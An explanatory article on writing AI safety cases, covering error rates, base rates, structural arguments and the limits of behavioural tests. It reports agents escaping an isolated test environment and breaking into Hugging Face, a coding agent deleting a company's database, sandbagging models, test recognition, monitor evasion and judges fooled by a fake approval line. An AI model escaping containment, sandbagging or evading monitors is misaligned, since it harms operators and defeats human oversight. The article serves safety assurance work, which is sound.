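# How AI safety cases should report error rates and evidence for safety claims

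## Safety cases and error rates: the basics

A safety case is a step-by-step argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to adopt them. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests and filters that sometimes give the wrong answer. Their error rate is how often this happens, and readers need to know it to judge how strong the evidence is.

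Most writing on AI safety cases starts from the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. It defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) both use this definition.

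*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable current general-purpose models.) In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope covers a model available to anyone with a free online account, and the case lapses once later improvements to the model exceed a stated buffer. The developer bears the burden of proof because the system is assumed to be unsafe at the start. A report that the developer ran all the standard tests is not yet a safety case, because it describes a process and the argument has to be about the outcome.

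### A small example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an "inability" argument: the model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards around it. Their subject is cyberattack. Cut down to a single branch, and with a defeater of the kind a reviewer might raise, the case runs like this:

- Top-level claim: deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
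- Sub-claim: the model cannot bring a technical non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
- Lower sub-claim: the model scores no higher than apprentices do on a suite of vulnerability-finding exercises.
- Evidence: the scores, and a record of how the testers ran the exercises.
- Defeater: the testers gave the model so few tools that its low score reflects the set-up.

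Arguments connect each claim in the safety case to the one below it. The developer gets from the top-level claim to the first sub-claim by decomposition, which breaks cyber risk into particular scenarios (who attacks, by what means, against what target) and addresses each. Goemans and colleagues choose the least demanding scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then uses substitution, which replaces a claim about real-world ability with a claim about a test score. Each step relies on a further claim that somebody has to defend. Decomposition assumes that the list of scenarios is complete, and substitution assumes that the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks.

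A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by which of these they target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that a non-expert broke into a power plant's network with the model's help. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable, such as a logging fault that lost half of the model's successes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference. The defeater in the list above is undercutting, because the score may be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the model could do with better tools.

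*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to write safety cases, uses "undercutting" slightly more broadly, to also cover insufficient evidence, as in "we did some testing, but not enough of it". An unmeasured error rate fits that description well.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that developers record the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how severe it would be. It also recommends keeping the record after a defeater is dismissed, so that a reviewer can check the dismissal. Some doubt usually remains, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates it by origin. For instance, doubt about the quality or sufficiency of the evidence needs different treatment from doubt about the world in which the system will be deployed.

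Two notations for safety cases are common. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the author draws a diagram of claims, the arguments that join them and the evidence at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the author draws a similar diagram using six types of element (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications). A goal is roughly a claim, and a solution is a piece of evidence.

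Drawing the diagram makes it easier to notice when a step is missing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a missing step in the template by Goemans and colleagues, which supports its claim about novel kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument linking the two. Part of that evidence is proof that the developer monitors for new attacks. The missing step is presumably something like "the monitoring would detect such an attack in time", which is a claim about an error rate.

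### From Windscale to frontier AI

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulation was moving from fixed rules to an approach in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator, who knows the plant better, argues that the plant meets it. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In 2024, AISI began a research programme on safety cases for frontier AI, and Anthropic published sketches that, by its own account, were not full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, and its *Managing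 frontier AI risk* listed them among the company's new processes that November. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that robust evidence of their effectiveness as a regulatory approach is lacking. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

### Error rates and the two-by-two table

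A traditional safety case can rely on the design, because engineers build to a specification and can check the product against it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, and that its behaviour changes with prompts and further tuning. A safety case for an AI system therefore relies heavily on testing.

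A safety case needs more evidence once the model can do the harmful thing, because the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose capability tests show that the model could give real help to an attacker. The developer must then argue that safeguards (refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and replies, and account bans) keep the risk below a threshold. The strength of that argument depends on how often the safeguards fail.

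In a hypothetical example, users hold 10,000 sessions with an AI assistant, 10 of which are harmful. A filter misses 10% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the session | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Filter lets it pass | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

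Each error rate is calculated from a single column. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter misses, here 1 in 10. Recall is one minus this rate, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags, here about 100 in 9,990.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, calculated across the top row. Here it is 9 in 109, or about 8%. It is this low despite the filter's respectable error rates because of the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are among all cases. Only one session in a thousand is harmful, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless sessions produces 100 false flags, compared with 9 correct ones.

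Precision therefore depends on both the filter and the traffic. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless sessions, the same filter catches 4,500 harmful sessions and raises 50 false alarms, so about 99% of its flags are correct. If a developer reports that figure without the test set's mix of harmful and harmless sessions, it will badly mislead anyone planning to staff a review team, even though it is true.

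Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The filter in the table classifies about 99% of sessions correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that a filter would get by never flagging anything.

Now suppose the developer tests the filter only on harmless sessions, perhaps because they are easier to collect than realistic attacks. The test gives a false-positive rate of 1% but no information about how often the filter misses harmful sessions.

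A second filter that flags one session in a hundred at random would also flag 1% of harmless sessions, so it would get the same test result as the first, even though it misses 99% of the harmful ones. Counting flags in ordinary use would hardly help distinguish the two, since over 10,000 sessions the first filter raises about 109 and the second about 100. A reviewer who read the flagged sessions would learn more, finding 9 harmful sessions from the first filter and probably none from the second. But the reviewer still wouldn't know whether those 9 were nine-tenths of the harmful sessions or a small fraction of them, because every missed session is among the roughly 9,891 that the first filter didn't flag. Reading a random thousand of those would give about a one in ten chance of finding the single harmful session it missed.

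OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case should report a monitor's false-positive rate alongside its recall, because a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but be useless.

### Where the errors enter

Capability tests, safeguards and graders all have error rates.

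A capability test gives a false negative when the model has the dangerous ability but the test fails to bring it out. An inability argument built on that test then has a false premise, and readers can't detect the error from the score. A false positive leads the developer to add safeguards that the model does not need.

The table shows the two errors a safeguard can make. An error rate measured in testing applies to real use only under certain conditions, which Clymer and colleagues state as separate sub-claims. The test requests have to represent what real users would ask, and the safeguards tested have to be no stronger than the ones deployed. The model also has to behave in the test as it would outside it, which would not hold if it could recognise the test and change its behaviour in response.

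It is easy to overlook errors made by the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a test output counts as a failure. Clymer and colleagues have the developer score each reply to a harmful request from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Suppose that 10 of 100 harmful requests get a useful answer, but the grader marks 3 of those answers as useless. The developer will report a failure rate of 7% instead of 10%, and the safety case may not mention the grader that caused the error.

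All these terms depend on what counts as "positive", which is a convention. In security monitoring, positive normally means dangerous. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an OpenAI rule that uses the term this way. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, meaning that a harmless event set it off. In an acceptance test, though, an author might call a pass the positive result, and a "false positive" would then be a dangerous system that passed. A safety case therefore has to define "positive" before it gives a rate. The safest wording avoids the term, as in "the filter missed 1 of 10 harmful sessions".

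### Would an unsafe system have produced the same result?

Error rates also determine how much a reassuring result should change anyone's opinion. If a red team, people whose job is to attack the system, spends a week on it and finds no way through, a reader should ask whether the team would also have found nothing in an unsafe system.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a safe system would survive a week of red-teaming 90% of the time, and an unsafe one would survive 60% of the time because the team is small and has little time. The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5. A reader who began at even odds should end at 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% probability that the system is safe. If the team were stronger, so that an unsafe system would survive only 5% of the time and a safe one still 90%, the ratio would be 18 and the same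 reader should end at about 95%. The report might contain the same sentence in both cases, "the red team found no way through".

The same arithmetic applies to the filter in the table. A flag is 90 times as likely for a harmful session as for a harmless one (90% against 1%). That is strong evidence, but the odds that the session was harmful were only 1 to 999 before the flag. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives 90 to 999, which is the same 8% probability calculated earlier.

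*Assurance 2.0* recommends that people writing a safety case assess how far each piece of evidence would also support the counterclaim, to guard against confirmation bias.

The 60% and the 5% in the red-team example are false-negative rates, the chance that the exercise passes an unsafe system. Estimating such a rate requires running the exercise on systems known to be unsafe. Even a modest number of these trials would give an upper confidence bound, the largest rate that is plausible given the data. A developer who has tested only safe systems can estimate the numerator of the ratio but not the denominator, which is the false-negative rate. That rate could be 5%, or it could be 90%, in which case the ratio is 1 and a pass is not evidence that the system is safe.

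## Structural arguments: safety from how a system is built

A developer can sometimes avoid relying on an error rate by building a system that cannot take the harmful action. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can't email customer records to a stranger if it has no way of sending anything. A structural argument claims that a system is safe because of how it is built. Safety cases usually combine structural arguments with two other kinds of support, and the three are easy to confuse.

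Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its shared files. The agent can't delete a file itself. It sends a request to an approval step, which checks the request and either deletes the file or refuses. The harm to avoid is a wrong deletion, meaning the loss of a file that the company needed. The developer could offer:

- A structural argument: the agent has no way to delete a file except through the approval step.
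- Behavioural evidence: in tests, the agent did not try to delete files that it should have kept.
- Efficacy evidence: when testers sent wrong requests to the approval step, it refused a measured share of them.

A simple sum shows how these fit together:

wrong deletions = (wrong requests × share the approval step misses) + wrong deletions by any other path

Behavioural evidence concerns the number of wrong requests, and efficacy evidence concerns the share that the approval step misses. The structural argument is that the last term is zero. If the agent makes 1,000 requests a month, 20 of them wrong, and the approval step misses 10% of wrong requests, the company loses 2 files a month. If nobody has measured the miss rate, the loss could be anywhere from 0 to 20 files. If nobody has counted the wrong requests either, it could be as high as 1,000. If the structural argument is false, the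 loss has no upper limit.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for an AI that contributes code to a robot, with a similar division. Its three claims are that the AI cannot scheme, that code oversight would catch harmful code, and that physical controls on the robot would prevent harm if such code got through. Capability tests could support the first claim, and the second needs a measured catch rate. The third is closest to a structural argument, but a physical control that has to detect danger before it acts would also need evidence of how well it works.

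### Building the argument

The developer starts by listing every path to the harm, including those that nobody intends the agent to use. For each path, the developer then shows that the design blocks it or routes it through the approval step, and writes down what has to be true for this to work. For the file agent, part of the result might look like this:

| Path to losing a file | What the design does about it | What has to be true |
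|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its delete tool | The tool only sends a request to the approval step | No other tool can delete files |
| The agent types a delete command | Its account has no permission to delete | The live settings match the documented ones |
| The agent overwrites a file with a blank one | The storage system keeps old versions | The agent can't erase old versions |
| The agent finds someone else's password or access key | The company keeps these on a separate machine | Nobody has left a copy where the agent can read it |
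| The agent writes a script that another program runs | Other programs ignore the agent's folder | The next software update doesn't change this |
| The agent alters the approval rules | It has no access to the machine that holds them | That machine has no flaw the agent can exploit |

Most of the evidence for the middle column comes from inspecting settings and trying each path. A single attempt can be quite informative, because a permission check should give the same result every time under the same settings. One refusal from a filter that judges content is much weaker evidence, since the filter might allow a request that is worded differently.

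The table leaves out the most important assumption, that the list of paths is complete. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) applies a weakest-link rule to the conclusions that a test environment for AI systems can support. Applied here, the rule means that five well-defended paths don't make up for a sixth that is open.

The developer of a safeguard often can't establish all of these assumptions alone. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that decides which tool calls an agent may make, and the gateway's limits. An agent that keeps its own built-in tools can act without consulting the gateway, and whoever deploys the agent decides whether it keeps them. A series of permitted calls can also cause harm that no single call would reveal. For example, the file agent might move a contract into a temporary folder, which needs no approval, and then ask to empty the folder, which sounds harmless.

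### When structure is enough

A structural argument can be enough on its own when the claim requires only that the system have no way to take a certain action. If the company drops the approval step and no account or tool available to the agent can delete or overwrite files, the safety case doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would try to delete the wrong one. Lee and colleagues give a similar example of deductive reasoning: a system with no external network access cannot send sensitive data out. Neither case has a false-negative rate to measure, because no component has to tell good actions from bad ones.

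A mathematical proof can also suffice if its assumptions hold in the deployed system. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a formally verified layer between an AI and the outside world, with a proof of which effects the layer can let through. The guarantee holds whatever the AI outputs, but it doesn't extend beyond the layer's interface, so it doesn't cover bugs in the programming language's runtime, the operating system, the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs) or the hardware. A safety case citing such a proof should list these exclusions as assumptions and give separate evidence for each.

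McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes a broader case for architecture. Every system that acts in the world has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its rules cover, and different teams usually draw them. Anything the system can do that no rule covers is a risk, and McCann calls a rule against something the system can't do "theater". In one of the paper's examples, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent puts the data into a web address and sends it out through its browsing tool. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which is theater because the agent has no access to them.

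McCann's remedy is to separate computation from effect. The agent's code can only produce a description of an action, and a single component checks the description and performs the action. Databases and operating systems already work roughly this way. A program submits a query or a system call, and other software checks whether it is allowed before carrying it out. With this separation, the check only has to look up whether a request carries the required permission, rather than predict what a program will do.

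Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless that property is true of all programs or of none. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the theorem to guardrails, the checks that sit between an agent and a computer. It shows that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program.

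These results rule out a perfect filter for arbitrary programs, but they don't give an error rate. Rice's theorem is consistent with a filter that misses one dangerous program in ten, one that misses one in a billion, and one that blocks everything, so a developer can't cite the theorem as a reason for not measuring a filter's error rate.

McCann also argues that small gaps in coverage add up over many actions. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, then over 100 independent actions there is a 63% chance that at least one falls outside its coverage. The arithmetic is right, but I would treat the figure as an illustration, because real agents repeat a few kinds of action many times, so their actions are not independent, and an unmonitored action may be harmless. An agent searching for a gap might find it much sooner.

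McCann acknowledges that a "structurally governed system with a bad policy faithfully executes the bad policy." For example, if the company's rule is to approve the deletion of anything more than a year old, the approval step will allow the deletion of tax records that the company must keep for longer, even when it works correctly. McCann also acknowledges that developers can't add this kind of structure to an existing system as an extra layer, and that most current agent frameworks would need rebuilding. The machine-checked proofs behind the argument are in a companion paper. McCann works at Mashin, a company in this field.

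### Hidden claims about efficacy

"Every deletion request passes through the approval step" is a structural claim. It can be mistaken for "the approval step stops wrong deletions", which is a claim about efficacy. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the approval step with one that approves everything. It would still be true that no file is deleted without approval, but the company could lose files it needs, because preventing that depends on how well the approval step works. Auditors make a related distinction between a control's design and its operation.

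*Owner-Harm* (2026) tests a layered defence for agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to follow. One layer, a verifier, contributed nothing to safety on the benchmark, although an architecture diagram would have shown it as additional protection. Its rules looked for suspicious command sequences inside files, but the attacks used ordinary tools for sending money, sending email and updating calendars, and produced no files for it to inspect.

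Arguments that rely on several layers of safeguards can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues classify the "barrier argument", that independent safeguards back each other up, as deductive. In their example, human review takes over when automated content filters fail. One can deduce from the design that a second barrier exists, but it takes empirical evidence to establish whether the reviewers would notice what the filters missed and whether reviewers and filters tend to fail on the same cases.

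### Rules that need a judge

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explains more precisely which rules a structure can enforce by itself. Its running example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules. The assistant may not pay any recipient more than a daily cap, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal information to an unapproved recipient. A program can enforce the first rule by adding up payments and the second by recording that access was revoked. The third requires a person or system to judge whether a text contains personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

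Counting is enough to check the file agent's limit of 50 deletions a day, so a safety case can treat that limit as structural. The rule "never delete a file that someone still needs" requires a judge, so the safety case needs error rates for it.

A gate that allows or blocks each action before it happens can't enforce every rule, even with perfect information about each action. Ray proves that it can enforce only rules whose violations show up at a definite point in the sequence of actions. For example, it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to allow or block each payment before any confirmation could arrive.

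When a rule depends on a fallible judge, the developer faces a trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions. Ray shows that the judge's information determines the best achievable trade-off, and that no wrapper or combination of checks using the same information can improve on it. Statistical calibration can guarantee a low average miss rate if the violations in the calibration data are representative of those in deployment, but sometimes only by blocking every action.

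This happened in Ray's experiments, where 23 AI judges scored 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. With a target miss rate of 5%, every calibrated judge blocked everything. This was probably due more to the small sample than to the judges, since splitting 35 attacks in half leaves 17 or 18 for calibration, and the standard method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% rate. With a 10% target, one judge missed about 1% of attacks but wrongly blocked 78% of harmless instructions. Adding a short line to the text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges Ray tested it on.

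Ray also tested gates on a running agent, with 949 episodes in each condition. The strictest gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 (4.7% to 0.4%), but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 5 attacks succeeded only when this gate was present, because blocking an action changed what the agent did next. A developer who only replays old logs through a filter would miss this effect.

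### Terms and categories of evidence

Authors use these terms differently. Some use "structural" for evidence about a model's internals, such as patterns of activity inside the network. McCann uses "behavioral" for filters as well as for training the model to behave well, whereas here a filter's catch rate counts as efficacy evidence. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, a sound guardrail blocks everything dangerous and a complete one blocks only what is dangerous, but McCann reverses the two terms. Anyone who calls a filter "sound" in a safety case should therefore state which error this rules out.

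Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to build their safety-case template. They sort evidence into seven families, and the table applies each family to the file agent.

| Evidence family | Example for the file agent | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests of the agent or of the approval step | Behavioural or efficacy claims |
| Comparative | A comparison of the agent's wrong requests with those of human staff | Behavioural claims |
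| Model-based | A simulation of yearly file losses | A total that depends on all three kinds of support |
| Expert-derived | A security engineer's review of the list of paths | The structural argument |
| Formal methods | A proof that no request can bypass the approval step | The structural argument |
| Operational and field data | Logs of requests, refusals and lost files | Any of the three |
| Mechanistic | An analysis of the model's internals as it chooses what to delete | Explanations of behaviour |

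The seven families sort evidence by how it was obtained, while the three-way distinction sorts it by the claim it supports. Both are useful, but a safety case may list "empirical evidence" that includes 10,000 tests of the agent and none of the approval step. The most ordinary structural evidence, such as a list of permissions or a network diagram, doesn't clearly fit any of the seven families.

Lee and colleagues also found that many safety cases don't specify quality criteria for their evidence, such as independence, coverage and recency. Recency matters a great deal for structural arguments, because a month-old list of permissions may not match the current system.

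### How structural arguments fail

A structural argument usually fails because nobody listed a certain path or because a setting is not what its owner believes. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software provider for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test area when it ran into a credentials problem, searched unrelated files and found an access token. The founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea that it could also delete storage volumes. If PocketOS had written a table like the one above, it might well have listed this token and marked it harmless.

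A larger failure followed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards switched off. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service. That service could reach the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service, used it to get online, and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later pointed out, correctly, that the environment had not given the models direct internet access, but the isolation claim was true only if they had no indirect access either.

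A second isolation assumption failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents were meant to work separately, but they used the package service as a message board to share what they had found, so an opening discovered by one agent became available to others. An argument that considers one agent at a time would not cover this sharing.

There were earlier signs that the isolation claim was false. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got back online the next day by another route. In safety-case terms, the first escape was a defeater for the claim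 that the list of paths was complete, and blocking the known routes did not resolve it.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) concludes from this and similar incidents that containment is better understood as a rule the whole system must keep enforcing than as a place where the agent sits. A configuration change can accidentally open a route out. OpenAI likewise warns that seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap, and that no single control should be assumed fully robust. It recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their security guarantees.

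Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. Removing a service supports a structural argument better than patching it, because the developer no longer has to assume that the service has no other flaws. For the paths that remain, the developer has to rely on people or programs to search for openings. These searches can miss some, so even the claim that the list is complete depends on a test with a false-negative rate.

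## Behavioural evidence: what test results can and cannot show

When a system's design leaves a model able to cause harm, the safety case has to make claims about the model itself. Most of the evidence for these claims is behavioural, meaning that it comes from records of what the model did or failed to do when people tested or used it.

Test results can settle some claims. One success shows that a capability is present. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into servers of that kind, even if it often failed on others. Testers can also estimate the size of a bias, with a margin of error, for inputs like those tested. For example, they might give an AI hiring assistant thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and measure the gap between its scores.

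An absence claim, which says that a model lacks some property, is much harder to support. The property might be a dangerous capability or a hidden objective (a goal that the model pursues without revealing it). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides the property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is then 1, and more tests of the same sort will not change that.

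This argument assumes that the concealment works every time. Suppose instead that a model with a hidden objective recognises 99% of tests and acts on its objective in a tenth of the rest. It would misbehave in about one in 1,000 tests, so it would have about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. Passing them all would be modest evidence that a model has no hidden objective, and further passes would strengthen it. But a developer rarely knows either rate, and without them can't tell how strong this evidence is.

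Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, for robustness to specified inputs and for narrow limits on capability. They object to using the same tests to rule out hidden objectives or deception, or to set an upper limit on catastrophic capabilities.

A clean result can mislead for reasons other than concealment. The test may not measure the intended property, the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out, or the model may behave differently in real use.

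### Whether the test measures the property

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses the term "construct validity" for whether a procedure measures the intended property. A small change in the procedure can reverse the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On two benchmarks built from practical work, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about its origin. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the rate at which the model recognises tests.

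*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly concludes from eight experiments on 37 open models that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which kind of test recognition the developer measured.

A test can also measure several abilities at once. A model that fails a long hacking exercise may be bad at hacking, or good at hacking but bad at keeping track of a long task. The second kind of model could become dangerous if someone gave it a better way to take notes.

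### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, and it can fail for mundane reasons. For example, Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model understated how well some other models could recognise tests.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that these two had kept their abilities, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The red team also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to raise false suspicions.

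A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training any of the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. The team relied heavily on reading transcripts and rewording prompts. The sandbaggers' mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. The blue team also had to contend with habits in the other three models that looked like evasion.

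In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Restoring the sandbagging models' performance matters more to a safety case than the failure to identify them. A developer who trains the model on a few correct answers before measuring a dangerous capability can report the resulting score without deciding whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure but warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. Training on correct answers to other tests didn't work, so the developer needs correct answers to the task being measured, and these may not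 exist for the most dangerous tasks.

The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round. Taylor and colleagues say this is too few to estimate how often their methods would detect sandbagging. A developer who writes "we checked for sandbagging and found none" is usually in a worse position, because they have no known sandbaggers to test their methods on.

### Whether the results carry over to real use

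Tests differ from deployment in many ordinary ways, such as the tools available and the length of the task. *The Evaluation Differential* calls the resemblance between the two "ecological validity". This resemblance matters more when the model can distinguish tests from deployment, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They report AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

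These scores measure what a model can tell when asked. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound because a model working on a task may never consider the question. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of transcripts also affects the result. In one experiment, all six models acting as judges rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a pool with many of those would make real use look easier to recognise.

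Developers often measure the rate at which a model remarks in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) explains why a fall in this rate is ambiguous. It cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test settings when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Between the same two models, the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who published only the rate of remarks would appear to have nearly eliminated test recognition, when it had increased.

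A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* describes direct evidence of an effect from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

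*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, gives a sense of how large the effect could be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups may differ in other ways, and suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so.

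If suspicion did cause the whole difference, its effect on the published figure would depend on how often it arose. If the unsafe rate in real use was 39%, testers would measure 36% with a fifth of episodes affected and 24% with all of them affected. A safety case that reports the unsafe rate should therefore also report how often the model recognised the test and how the developer determined this. Li and colleagues also want recognition scores published alongside benchmark results.

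### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a safety case that relies on behavioural tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Because this is an inability argument, DeepMind did not have to show that the model's goals were good.

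Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness covers knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to get things done, and looking for more.

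DeepMind supported the first branch partly with published work on how scheming might arise and partly with an analogy to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

For the second branch, DeepMind ran 16 tests, five on stealth and 11 on situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to hide the traces of a forbidden action, and in another it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. The other three involved breaking rules in a long strategic task, patterns in oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision. In nine of the situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing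 a broken tool and finding information in logs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on most of these tests, including covering its tracks and evading the monitor. The decision test gave DeepMind's argument less support, since models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind still concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, and expected this to hold for immediate successors released within four months.

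DeepMind listed many of the weaknesses itself. It had few human scores for comparison, and those were noisy. It called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledged that poor elicitation, sandbagging or test recognition could explain the failures.

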